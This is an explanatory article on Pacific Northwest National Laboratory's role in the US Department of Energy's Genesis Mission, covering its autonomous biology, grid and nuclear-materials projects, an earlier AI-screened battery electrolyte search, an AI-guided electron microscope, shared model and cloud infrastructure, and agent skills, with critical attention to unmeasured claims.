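# Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's projects in the Genesis Mission

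## PNNL, the Genesis Mission and the February 2026 announcement

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is a US government research laboratory in Richland, Washington. It takes part in the Genesis Mission, a national programme that the US Department of Energy (DOE) began in November 2025 to speed up research by linking AI, supercomputers, scientific instruments and data. On 17 February 2026 PNNL presented three of its projects in the programme, which involve automating biology, running the electric grid and studying nuclear weapons materials.

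### The laboratory

PNNL dates from 1965. It is one of 17 national laboratories that DOE owns, and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, runs it for DOE. DOE's Office of Science, the country's largest single supporter of basic research in the physical sciences, supports the laboratory. PNNL (2026) counts chemistry, Earth sciences, biology and data science as its main strengths, which it applies to energy and national security.

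That mixture explains why one laboratory works on both microbes and plutonium. Its campus houses the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL), a DOE facility for biology research that outside researchers can also use. PNNL traces its experience with uranium and plutonium to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs about two decades before the laboratory was founded.

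### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The plan is to train AI on the scientific datasets that federal agencies have built up over decades, which Trump called the world's largest collection.

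To do this, DOE has to build the American Science and Security Platform described in the order. It would combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing with AI models for particular sciences, software that can plan and run parts of a study, controlled access to public and proprietary data, and tools for automated experiments and manufacturing. According to PNNL, DOE owns some of the most advanced scientific instruments in the world, but until now they have worked in isolation at individual laboratories. The platform would connect them so that software could interpret data from several instruments together and propose the next experiment.

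Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the work inside DOE and has put Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, in charge of it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other federal agencies. All 17 national laboratories take part. According to the launch announcement, which PNNL reprinted in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), DOE can draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, along with companies and universities.

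Trump's order gave DOE 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges for the Mission, 90 days to identify the available computing and 120 days to choose a first set of data and models. DOE had 240 days to review which federal laboratories could run AI-directed experiments with robots. By 21 August 2026, day 270, it was to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. The Secretary must also report to the president every year on the platform's status and on outcomes such as measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes, with the first report due by 24 November 2026. The order provided no money and made the whole effort subject to the funds that Congress appropriates.

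On the day of the order, DOE announced the Mission's best-known goal, which is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order itself does not include this goal. DOE repeated it in February 2026, this time for US research and development, while Kratsios spoke of doubling "the pace of discovery", a slightly different aim. Neither announcement gives a baseline or a method of measurement. Counts of papers, experiments per dollar and products on the market could each give a different answer in 2035, so the goal is hard to test as it stands.

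At the launch, PNNL described its part broadly as using AI for autonomous discovery in chemistry, materials and biology, faster environmental permitting, and a reliable and secure grid. It has since taken on roles in the programme's shared work. PNNL's *Genesis Mission* page divides the programme into five "pillars": AI models and agents; data; computing and experimental facilities; the national challenges; and partnerships with industry. PNNL co-leads the technical team for the models.

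### Foundation models, agents and autonomous laboratories

Three terms recur in almost every Genesis document. The Department of Energy's plans in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* include examples of the first two.

A **foundation model** is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. For example, DOE intends to train one on more than 30 years of operating data from its nuclear waste plants so that it can predict how a process will behave at laboratory, pilot and full scale.

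An **AI agent** is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools or instruments. DOE wants agents that invent and test new ways to purify plutonium and pass only the best options to scientists for review.

In an **autonomous laboratory**, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. For example, a robot might grow a microbe in a hundred nutrient mixtures overnight, and software might then compare the growth and pick the mixtures to try in the morning.

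A conventional laboratory robot works through a list of experiments that a person wrote, while an autonomous laboratory changes the list as results come in. This matters when the possible combinations of temperature, ingredients and timing far outnumber the experiments anyone could run. DOE also wants autonomous laboratories because they produce more data for training AI models and because machines repeat a procedure more consistently than people do.

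### The 26 challenges

On 12 February 2026, DOE published a list of 26 challenges, six more than the order required, in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). For each one, DOE described the problem, how AI might solve it, why DOE is well placed to try, and the benefit it expects. The subjects range from the construction of buildings to the search for a unified account of physics, but eleven of the 26 are in DOE's oldest area of work: nuclear power, fusion, nuclear cleanup, and nuclear weapons and security.

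The Department of Energy (DOE) fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* also calls the challenges, which are DOE's priorities in energy, science and security, "stress tests" for the platform. If the connected system of data, models and instruments works, it should shorten real projects. DOE aims to cut the time to a solution from years to months.

Four of the challenges bear directly on the projects that PNNL presented a few days later:

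- **Biotechnology.** Living systems are hard to design because small changes can have disproportionate effects, and each round of development is slow and expensive. DOE wants AI to connect an organism's genes with its phenotype (its observable traits, such as how fast it grows) and to guide autonomous experiments. It names EMSL among the facilities that make this feasible.
- **Autonomous laboratories.** DOE sees the traditional, human-driven cycle of hypothesis and experiment as a bottleneck that leaves costly equipment underused. It would build AI, robotics and real-time analysis directly into the experiment.
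- **The electric grid.** Demand is rising because of data centres, manufacturing and electrification. Utilities hold the critical data but have little appetite for risk and a limited ability to develop new technology, so DOE proposes to bring their data together with its own computing and test sites.
- **Materials for nuclear deterrence.** Before a new material can go into a weapon, the people responsible have to qualify it, meaning that they must show it will perform as required. DOE wants one digital process that runs from the first formulation to production and catches faults along the way, which would reduce the amount of separate testing.

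Only the grid challenge has numerical targets that can be checked later, and DOE has published two versions of them. In the full list, DOE aims for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of "at least 10%" in the cost and reliability of electricity. The press announcement instead makes 10% the maximum, describing the improvement as "up to 10 percent".

### The release of 17 February 2026

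PNNL published its announcement, *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science Through Genesis AI for Science Mission*, five days after DOE's list. In it, the laboratory picked out three projects as the best examples of its contribution. The first is the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), a biology network. The second is a grid project, which had no short name. The third is Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS), a nuclear project within a wider effort by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for US nuclear weapons.

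| Project | Purpose | Lead | PNNL's role | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL | Give scientists access to a shared network of automated biology laboratories | Shared among laboratories, including PNNL | Shares the lead; works on AI that combines data from different instruments | Three other DOE national laboratories |
| Grid project | Help grid operators with planning, forecasting and decisions | National Laboratory of the Rockies | Core technical contributor | Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories as co-leads; five more supporting laboratories; grid operators as testers |
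| ACMAS | Analyse nuclear weapons materials much faster | PNNL | Leads; designs AI that runs electron microscopes | NNSA, whose weapons programme the work serves |

PNNL's responsibility varies considerably by project. ACMAS is its own project. In OPAL, it shares the lead within a group of four laboratories, though it did not name the other three in the release. The grid project involves nine laboratories and is led by the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, which was called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until late 2025.

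Nearly everything PNNL described in February was still planned. The OPAL researchers "will work toward" a system that translates between instruments. The laboratories had yet to train the model for the proposed grid platform, and grid operators would test it only after that. Marcelo Elizondo, one of the technical leads of PNNL's grid team, said, "We're hoping that AI models can be useful". ACMAS was somewhat further along, since PNNL wrote that the team "is designing and deploying" its system. It is also the only one of the three projects for which PNNL gave a numerical target and a baseline. The laboratory had processed fewer than 10 samples of an important uranium alloy in three years, and it aims to analyse 10 every three months by the end of the project.

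The release mentions some finished work, but none of it is a result of these projects. EMSL had recently commissioned an automated system for microbes that live without oxygen, but PNNL reported no findings from it. PNNL and the National Laboratory of the Rockies had also completed a long study of the national transmission network, which PNNL cited as the kind of work that Genesis should speed up. PNNL offered no experimental finding, accuracy figure or comparison with existing methods for OPAL, the grid project or ACMAS. It expected the combination of instruments, robots and AI to compress years of work into "months, weeks or even hours", but gave no measurements to support that range. All five people quoted in the release work at PNNL.

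None of this is surprising less than three months after the executive order. Federal leaders in the programme told GovCIO Media & Research, in *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission* (2026), that they were in the "storming phase", a management term for the unsettled period in which a new team works out who does what. They were still setting up the infrastructure for testing and scaling AI research. The February release is good evidence of what PNNL intended and who had agreed to do what, but evidence that the methods work has to come from the separate records of each project.

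### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The vocabulary in DOE's documents changed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026), federal departments and agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, contracts, grants and publications stay as they are.

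The new name covers the same technology as the old one because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Even a simple program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand qualifies. The name is easy to misunderstand because AI developers use "superintelligence", normally as one word, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The White House argued that current systems have outgrown the word "artificial". The order also tells Kratsios to propose a new legal definition, so the two terms may come to mean different things.

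DOE adopted the term within days. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 8 October, refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", although Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in that announcement still had "AI" in their names. On 18 September 2026, DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page described the programme as uniting laboratories, industry and academia "to harness AI for breakthroughs". Berkeley Lab, another DOE laboratory, now has almost the same sentence on its own Genesis page, with "super intelligence (SI), commonly referred to as artificial intelligence (AI)" in place of "AI".

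PNNL has been slower to switch from "AI" to "SI". Its releases of February and July 2026 use "AI" because they predate the order, but its main *Genesis Mission* page, which carries a banner for the programme's first anniversary, still used "AI" throughout in December 2026. One possible reason is that the order addresses federal departments and agencies, whereas a contractor runs PNNL. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a contractor runs Berkeley Lab too. In practice, "SI" in a DOE award notice and "AI" on a PNNL project page refer to the same thing, so a change of label does not mean that a project has become more capable.

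## PNNL's AI experiments before the Genesis Mission, 2024 to 2025

In its February 2026 release, PNNL called the Genesis Mission "a monumental expansion" of the exploratory work it had begun with Microsoft in 2024, a search for a new battery material. The team published figures for almost every step of that search. In the same period, PNNL was developing AutoEM, an electron microscope that AI helps to steer, and AT SCALE, a research programme on automating materials production.

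### The search for a solid electrolyte

A battery's electrolyte is the material that ions (charged atoms) move through as the battery charges and discharges. In most lithium-ion batteries it is a liquid that can catch fire. A solid electrolyte could be safer, but it has to let ions through easily, block electrons and withstand the voltages inside the battery, and few materials do all three well.

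Microsoft supplied the AI models and cloud computing, and PNNL's chemists made and tested the resulting materials. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the search as a series of filters, with the fastest calculations first so that the slow ones ran on fewer materials.

| Filter | Method | Materials left |
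|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | Swapping elements in known crystals | 32,598,079 |
| Stable enough to exist | AI | 589,609 |
| At least a tenth lithium; blocks electrons | AI | 8,795 |
| Survives battery voltages | AI, with a physics check to follow | 583 |
| Lets lithium move easily | Simulation of moving atoms, with forces from AI | 147 |
| Affordable, soft and light | Rules about elements, and AI predictions | 23 |

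The team built the starting pool without AI by taking crystal structures from a standard database and replacing their elements with others of the same charge, using 54 elements in all.

Chemists would normally find out which of these materials could exist by using density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. DFT is accurate but slow, so Microsoft trained a neural network called M3GNet on DFT results for 117,970 materials to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. The software moved each candidate's atoms until they settled, then compared the candidate's energy with that of competing compounds. A material that would release a lot of energy by breaking up into others is unlikely to last.

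Other AI models predicted whether each remaining material would block electrons and at what voltages it would break down. About 800 materials passed, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024), and the team used DFT only at that point, to recheck the AI's predictions. The team then simulated how lithium moves through 583 materials at 800 and 1,200 kelvin (about 530 and 930 °C). The last filters removed materials with expensive elements, stiff materials that would make poor contact with the electrodes, and dense materials that would add weight. Of the 23 materials left, 18 had compositions nobody had reported before.

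The whole search ran on about 1,000 virtual machines for less than 80 hours, or roughly nine years of work for a single machine. About 90% of the computing time went to AI and 10% to conventional simulation, according to Microsoft's *Discoveries in weeks, not years*. Microsoft has said in one account that its models are 1,500 times faster than DFT, and in another that they are "up to half a million times" faster. Both figures are for single calculations, so neither measures how much faster the project went.

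The filters were also strict enough to reject good materials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most known solid electrolytes would not have passed. They had trained the models only on perfectly ordered crystals, although many of the best lithium conductors are disordered. A material's absence from the final 23 is therefore only weak evidence that it would make a poor electrolyte.

### What PNNL made and measured

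The team picked four yttrium chlorides to make in the laboratory. In three of them lithium was the only mobile ion, and simulations predicted a room-temperature conductivity (a measure of how easily ions flow) of between 1.12 and 12.17 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). Each attempt to make these three instead produced the same well-known form of lithium yttrium chloride, Li₃YCl₆.

The fourth, Na₂LiYCl₆, had the lowest predicted conductivity, 0.12 mS/cm, but it was the one PNNL managed to make. Its X-ray pattern matched the predicted structure, although some unreacted lithium chloride remained in the sample. It was also the most stable of the four in the calculations, which put it 15 millielectronvolts per atom above the most stable alternative, compared with 24 to 39 for the others. The AI model's error on test materials was 29.9 millielectronvolts per atom, so the model alone could not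 reliably distinguish between candidates this close in stability.

Na₂LiYCl₆ is a new composition that keeps the structure of the known compound Na₃YCl₆ but replaces a third of its sodium with lithium. At 100 °C, PNNL measured a conductivity of 0.0022 mS/cm, against 0.00006 mS/cm for the original sodium compound. These figures give an improvement of about 37 times, although Chen and colleagues describe it as more than two orders of magnitude.

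The measured conductivity was also far below the prediction. Even at 100 °C, it was about 55 times lower than the simulations had predicted for room temperature, and solid electrolytes conduct less well as they cool. If the energy barrier the team measured (0.6 electronvolts) holds down to room temperature, the conductivity there is about 0.00003 mS/cm, several thousand times lower than predicted. One likely reason is that the team simulated a perfect crystal at 700 to 1,000 kelvin and extrapolated to room temperature, whereas the real sample was a pressed powder.

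Microsoft's AI-driven simulations in the earlier filter also used M3GNet, a type of model that can greatly overestimate conductivity. *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Solid Ion Conductors* (Du, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on Li₃YCl₆. M3GNet gave a conductivity of 15.0 mS/cm, compared with 0.50 mS/cm from a more careful simulation. A newer model, MatterSim, gave 0.46 mS/cm. The same search would probably produce a more reliable shortlist today.

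Microsoft highlighted a reduction in lithium of about 70% compared with existing lithium-ion batteries. Na₂LiYCl₆ has one lithium atom where Li₃YCl₆ has three, but a battery's electrodes also contain lithium, so the reduction for a whole battery could be much smaller. Conductivity also fell as the team added sodium.

Vijay Murugesan, who leads the materials group at PNNL, told Microsoft that the sodium and lithium ions "seem to help each other". Later evidence from a closely related material, with indium instead of yttrium, suggests otherwise. In *Structure and ion conducting properties of mixed-alkali Na3–xLixInCl6 solid electrolytes*, Le Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) concluded that lithium carried nearly all the current while the sodium hardly moved. The yttrium compound may behave differently, but the idea that the two ions cooperate needs more evidence.

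### What AI sped up

AI made it practical to screen millions of materials, which nobody could have made and tested, and for which DFT calculations would have taken far longer than 80 hours. Murugesan explained that the shortlist also saved time in the laboratory, because chemists could skip much of the usual trial and error and concentrate on the best candidates. PNNL (2024) reported that it took less than nine months to get from the simulated candidates to a working battery, "a blink of an eye compared with traditional methods". The 80 hours of screening were only about 1% of the project.

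People rather than AI did the making and testing, much of it by hand. Shannon Lee, a PNNL materials scientist, ground the ingredients with a mortar and pestle, pressed them into a pellet the size of a dime and heated it in a vacuum tube. The process took at least ten hours, which Lee called "relatively quick", since some materials take a week or two. PNNL then built a prototype battery and ran it at room temperature and at about 80 °C. Neither PNNL nor Microsoft gave its capacity or how many charges it lasted, and Chen and colleagues said the battery tests were still under way. A commercial design would need hundreds of test batteries and thousands of charging cycles.

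It is hard to say how long chemists would have taken to find Na₂LiYCl₆ without AI. The compound lies between two known ones, so it is a fairly small step for a chemist already working on either. But researchers had assumed that lithium and sodium ions were too different in size to share a solid electrolyte, which was a reason not to try. PNNL did not run a parallel search without AI, and Microsoft paid for the laboratory's experiments, so the claim that AI cut "years" to "weeks" is an informed estimate by the people who did the work.

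In January 2024, PNNL wrote that the compound needed more work to compete with published benchmarks. Brian Abrahamson, the lab's chief digital officer, said that the chemistry might not work at larger scale and that the speed of the discovery mattered more.

### The material since 2024

Chen and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in the summer of 2024. Neither PNNL nor Microsoft appears to have released further battery results since. Microsoft was a partner in the programme by 17 February 2026, the day of PNNL's Genesis release, and that day it still described the compound as one "for potential battery applications".

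Other materials conduct much better. Li₃YCl₆, the compound that PNNL kept making by accident, reaches 0.5 mS/cm at room temperature. Liu, Xia and Jiang (2026), in *Computational screening of amorphous lithium trivalent-metal chloride solid-state electrolytes*, cite two glass-like lithium chlorides that exceed 10 mS/cm. A different change also worked better on the sodium compound that PNNL started from. Replacing half its yttrium with niobium raised the conductivity to about 0.01 mS/cm at room temperature without any lithium, according to *Influence of aliovalent substitution on structure and dynamics in sodium halide Na3−2xY1−xNbxCl6* (2026).

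The size of the search is no longer remarkable either. *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (Parackal, 2026) covered over a thousand times as many candidates. PNNL's more distinctive contribution was to test a few predictions in the laboratory and publish the results, including the three failures.

### AutoEM, the AI-guided microscope

Examining a material after chemists have made it can also be slow. A scanning transmission electron microscope passes a narrow beam of electrons through a very thin sample and builds an image point by point. The operator normally decides where to look, takes the image, judges it and moves on. AutoEM (Autonomous Electron Microscope) automates part of this routine.

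The most detailed account is *An Automated Scanning Transmission Electron Microscope Guided by Sparse Data Analytics* (2021), by Olszta, Hopkins and colleagues. It does not use the name AutoEM, but most of the AutoEM team co-wrote it. They wanted to avoid the usual way of training a neural network to recognise features in images, which takes between 100 and more than 10,000 hand-labelled images. Researchers studying an unfamiliar material rarely have that many.

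Their solution was few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new category from a handful of examples. It works like this:

1. The developers train a network once on a large collection of images, so that it can already pick out general visual patterns.
2. The microscope takes its first few pictures of the sample. The software divides one of them into small squares, which the team calls "chips".
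3. The user labels between two and ten chips for each category, such as "particle" and "background".
4. The model sorts every other chip in that picture, and in all later ones, into these categories. It produces a coloured map, a count of each feature and the coordinates of each one.

The user can change the categories during an experiment without retraining the underlying network. Olszta and colleagues demonstrated the system on flakes of molybdenum trioxide. It could separate all the flakes from the background, or distinguish the flakes lying flat from those standing on edge.

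The coordinates let the model steer the microscope. The instrument first photographs an area in a fixed grid, regardless of what is there. The user then chooses a type of feature, but no longer has to find every example of it. A central program turns the coordinates of each example into commands for the stage, the moving platform that holds the sample, so the microscope can return to each one and change the magnification or the detector.

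The microscope's stage does not always stop exactly where the software sends it, so the team wrote a program that lines up overlapping pictures by their content. Olszta and colleagues proposed automatic steering only for magnifications of about 20,000 to 25,000 times, because small errors in position and focus matter much more at higher magnifications.

They reported neither the accuracy of the sorting nor the time it saved. The best-known speed figure comes from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), with which the project's leader, Steven Spurgeon, is now affiliated. The university says AutoEM allows analyses "up to 1,000 times faster than traditional methods". This is an upper limit, and it is hard to assess without knowing which task it refers to. AutoEM won an R&D 100 Award, an international prize for new technology, in 2024 after nearly seven years of work (University of Colorado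 Boulder, *R&D 100 Winners for 2024 are Announced*, 2024).

In *Mind the Gap* (Smeaton, Glaws and colleagues, 2025), Spurgeon, two PNNL colleagues and their co-authors acknowledged how far "the reality of autonomous characterization" is from "AI aspirations". The original system was in a PNNL laboratory for radioactive materials, and PNNL now plans to use autonomous microscopes on uranium alloys in ACMAS.

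### AT SCALE and the automation of synthesis

In the battery project, people made the materials using mortars and furnaces. PNNL's AT SCALE programme (Adaptive Tunability for Synthesis and Control via Autonomous Learning on Edge) addresses that step. It aims to create a closed loop in which instruments monitor a material as it forms and software immediately adjusts the process. In October 2024, PNNL described this as going "beyond automation into autonomy" in *Accelerating Materials Discovery with AI*.

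One PNNL project would use such a loop in pulsed laser deposition, in which a laser vaporises a solid target and the vapour settles on a surface as a thin film. Getting the right amount of lithium into the film is difficult. Sensors would measure light from the vapour as it travels to the surface and track the film as it grows, and an AI system would use both signals to adjust the settings during the run. Other projects cover the growth and peeling of sheets a few atoms thick, and software for sharing data between experiments.

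The "edge" in the name refers to computing next to the instrument. Corrections must arrive before the film has formed, so one team is designing a way to generate custom chip circuits that can run AI models beside the microscope. Like most of AT SCALE, this work is described as planned, and PNNL's project summaries give no measured gains in speed or quality.

People would still set the programme's goal. Sergei Kalinin, a University of Tennessee professor with a joint post at PNNL, argued in 2024 that much of the benefit of machine learning is wasted when a person has to pass messages between the instrument and the algorithm. But he thinks people must define the "reward", the result that the algorithm is meant to maximise.

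## The shared AI models and computing that PNNL helps to run

On 10 December 2025, just over two weeks after Trump's executive order, DOE announced $320 million of awards for AI in science, mostly at the national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million to lead the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which helps research teams build AI models. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud (AmSC), which hosts models and scientific data for researchers. Other awards funded research that applies computing to particle physics, nuclear science and other fields.

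Some of this work predates the Genesis Mission. DOE first opened some of the awards in 2024 (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Part of the money came from a July 2025 budget law, which gave DOE $150 million for steps towards self-improving AI models, mainly cleaning and preparing scientific data.

### What a research team gets

Microsoft supplied the AI models and computing for a single project, the battery search. ModCon and AmSC should provide similar help to teams across DOE on an ongoing basis.

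ModCon has four core teams, according to the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026). The largest technical effort, BASE, writes software that any model team can reuse. The other three collect good ways of using AI in research, prepare and catalogue data, and draw up agreements with companies.

AmSC gives researchers shared access to computers, instruments and data that the laboratories already have. Twelve laboratories, including PNNL, contribute to it. Without it, a researcher at one laboratory may need a separate account and approval to use a machine at another. When DOE demonstrated the platform in July 2026, an Oak Ridge director told FedScoop that the Mission's technical lead had particularly emphasized a single sign-on. Once a ModCon tool is ready for general use, it moves onto AmSC as a supported service, where researchers can find and run it.

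### PNNL's posts

Rick Stevens of Argonne directs ModCon. His deputy is Court Corley, PNNL's chief scientist for AI, who presented the plans for linking the two programmes in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026). Nathan Hodas of PNNL co-leads BASE with Stefan Wild of Berkeley Lab. Hodas also runs its safety and security group, where five of the eight people listed in April 2026 worked at PNNL.

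In AmSC, PNNL is responsible for connecting commercial cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet. The aim is a hybrid system in which a team can use DOE's supercomputers and a company's servers together. Roger Cass leads the work, and Robert Rallo is its principal investigator. Dave Florey, another PNNL researcher, is the liaison between ModCon and AmSC, a post PNNL previously gave to Neeraj Kumar.

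These posts give PNNL more influence over how other laboratories build and check their models than its part in any single project would, but they do not make it the owner of either programme.

### From raw data to a scientist at another laboratory

DOE does not appear to have published an account of a model going through every stage of this system, but its descriptions of the separate services show the intended route. A model that predicts the pulse intensity of an instrument such as an X-ray laser can serve as an example.

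The team might start with years of sensor logs in several formats. Under ModCon's working definition, data are "AI-ready" if a program can load them directly and they come with enough description to interpret the numbers. ModCon is building a toolkit that lets a researcher hand much of the conversion to an AI agent such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex. The agent can also draft a data card, a short structured record of what the dataset contains, who made it and how others may use it.

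For the most valuable datasets, ModCon also wants a longer datasheet written by people, because only the staff who took the measurements may know, for instance, that one sensor was unreliable for a whole winter.

Training a large model can waste a great deal of computing time if the team has too little data for it. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing used to train it, so a team can train a few small versions and estimate whether a large one would be worthwhile. Hodas and Neil Getty of Argonne are preparing standard guidance on this for all the model teams.

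The team validates the finished model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed data and scoring. ModCon's evaluation software records the average error and flags odd results in rare cases and answers that break known constraints, such as a pulse with negative energy. Specialists in the subject then review the results. A public leaderboard will compare models on the same tasks, and each benchmark must come with its data, software environment and a reference solution so that others can repeat the test.

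Hodas's safety group adds a second set of checks, carried out by AI agents:

- A "fingerprinting" agent reads the model's code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and examples of its output, and compiles a file for the other agents.
- An uncertainty agent estimates how far the team can trust the predictions.
- Red-team agents look for weaknesses to exploit, and blue-team agents try to defend against them.
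- An explainability agent helps the team understand how the model gets from an input to an answer.

The team can run the checks on a laptop or set them to start automatically whenever someone changes the code. It then receives a report with suggested actions. The agents rely on large language models and may all miss the same fault, so a clean report is useful but doesn't guarantee that there are no faults.

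The team then publishes a model card, which lists the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. ModCon had collected more than 330 model and agent cards by April 2026. It was also developing an "AI Discovery Engine" with PNNL that takes a request in ordinary language, searches these cards and proposes a workflow. A scientist at another laboratory could describe a problem, find the pulse model, read its limitations and run it through AmSC.

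After that, parts of the instrument age and operators change its settings, so the model's predictions gradually move away from the measurements, a problem known as drift. ModCon's APEIRON software monitors for drift and triggers further training on new data. The retrained model then needs new tests, because the earlier scores apply only to the old version.

Much of this was unfinished in April. The APEIRON team was still working on large-scale deployment, and the leaderboard was running on a development site. The first stage is probably the slowest. Gil said in a November 2026 interview that making existing datasets AI-ready would still take "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

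### Four seed projects

ModCon began with 14 seed teams, each building models for one area of science. When it asked some of them what they most needed, seven chose surrogates, which are fast AI models that imitate slow simulations. Five chose help with writing code, and five chose adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to make a model fail.

PNNL contributes to six of the seed projects. Two concern biology and the electric grid. The other four are less prominent, and PNNL has so far described what it plans to build in them but has not reported results.

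The CM²US project aims to map the supply of critical minerals from mine to market, so that planners can see how a change at one point affects the rest. Other laboratories are developing several types of AI model for this. PNNL is extending its Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates how economies use energy, land and water, to cover the supply chain from extraction to manufacturing. The project will use the extended model as the benchmark for comparing the AI models, but it is itself a simulation, so an AI model that agrees with it could share its mistakes. Checking the AI models against past shortages or price rises would be a useful second test. The team's contact for data is Steven Spurgeon, who led AutoEM and is now at the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

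**Microelectronics design.** Some instruments produce data faster than they can send them to a distant computer. A custom chip beside the instrument could process the data instead, but few scientists know how to design one. PNNL is building AI agents to help them. The agents will pass a scientist's requirements to SODA, PNNL's software for generating hardware designs, using MLIR, a compiler framework that translates a program through a series of intermediate forms. The chips would resemble the custom circuits planned for use beside microscopes in AT SCALE. The main benefit PNNL promises is a much shorter development time, but it gives no figure.

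**Quantum algorithms.** Quantum computers need their own algorithms, and many known ones offer only a quadratic speedup. To find one item among a million in no particular order, an ordinary computer may need a million steps and a quantum computer about a thousand. Theorists proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on this kind of search. Larger speedups, like the one expected for factoring large numbers, depend on some structure in the problem that the algorithm can exploit. The project aims to find more such cases with the help of AI. PNNL will use large language models to develop algorithms for searching and otherwise handling quantum data, along with systems to verify them. The algorithms need checking because a language model can propose one that looks plausible but is wrong.

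**Chemistry code.** DOE has built up its scientific software over decades, and much of it was written for older computers. This project uses AI to adapt that software to graphics processors (GPUs), which now do most of the calculation in large supercomputers. PNNL's part is an agent system for computational chemistry. It will learn from existing DOE code, records of how compilers translated that code, and the measured performance of programs such as NWChem, a chemistry package that PNNL developed. The agents will then write, speed up and check new versions. A faster version is useful only if its energies and forces match the original's within a tolerance that chemists accept, so this is the easiest of the four projects to test.

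### The October 2026 skills release

Skills give a general-purpose AI agent information it may lack, such as how a particular laboratory labels its files. On 15 October 2026, PNNL announced a set of them under the headline *PNNL and Berkeley Lab Lead Genesis Mission Skills Release*. A day later, Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory issued its own notice, *'Genesis Agent Skills' Release to Support Innovation Across the Genesis Mission*, which Targeted News Service carried. It described public software offering "plain-language access to reusable guidance and tools" for building, evaluating and improving AI systems.

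The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* page describes the collection as skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work. The skills contain specialist knowledge, connections to scientific data sources and repeatable methods for computational research.

A skill is a folder. Under the open standard that DOE adopted, Agent Skills, the folder must contain one text file with a name, a description and a set of instructions. The author can add scripts for the agent to run, reference documents and templates. ModCon's data toolkit already included a skill for producing data cards in April. An agent would use a skill like that in three stages:

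1. When it starts, the agent reads only the name and description of each available skill.
2. A researcher asks it to document a new dataset. The agent recognises that the data-card skill fits the request and reads the full instructions.
3. The agent follows them, opening the template or running a script when it needs to.

Loading skills in stages lets an agent have hundreds available without filling its working memory with instructions it doesn't need for the current task. It also means that the agent may never open a good skill whose description is vague.

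The standard does not require authors to prove that their skills work. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, notes that they can include examples and define how to check the result. A script could confirm that every required field in a data card has an entry, but only someone who knows the dataset could confirm that the entries are true. To find out whether the skill helps, a laboratory would need to give an agent the same tasks with and without it and compare the results. ModCon designed its evaluation software to score agents as well as models, so the software could run this test. Neither PNNL nor DOE appears to have published such a comparison for the Genesis skills.

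The skills could make DOE partly dependent on Anthropic, because DOE says they use extra features of Claude Code, and those parts may not work with another company's agent. A laboratory could still move the rest of a Genesis skill, since more than 70 agent platforms support the standard that the skills follow. Anthropic created the standard, but on 22 October 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, where a committee from several companies will govern it.

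### What the companies contribute

DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to connect companies, universities and non-profit organisations with the national laboratories. The research institute RTI International (2026) says that TechWerx, a partnership organisation it operates, administers the consortium. By April, DOE had signed memoranda with 26 initial partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. Membership reached about 40 in July and about 70 in November.

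Wilkinson puts industry's commitments to the whole Genesis Mission at $2.5 billion, nearly eight times the December 2025 awards. Much of this is computing time and access to AI models, so DOE cannot spend it on salaries or laboratory equipment. Its real value will depend on how much of it researchers use and on the prices the companies assumed. Microsoft's $60 million commitment of July 2026 is narrower. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes work on automating reactor control and reducing the paperwork for nuclear licences.

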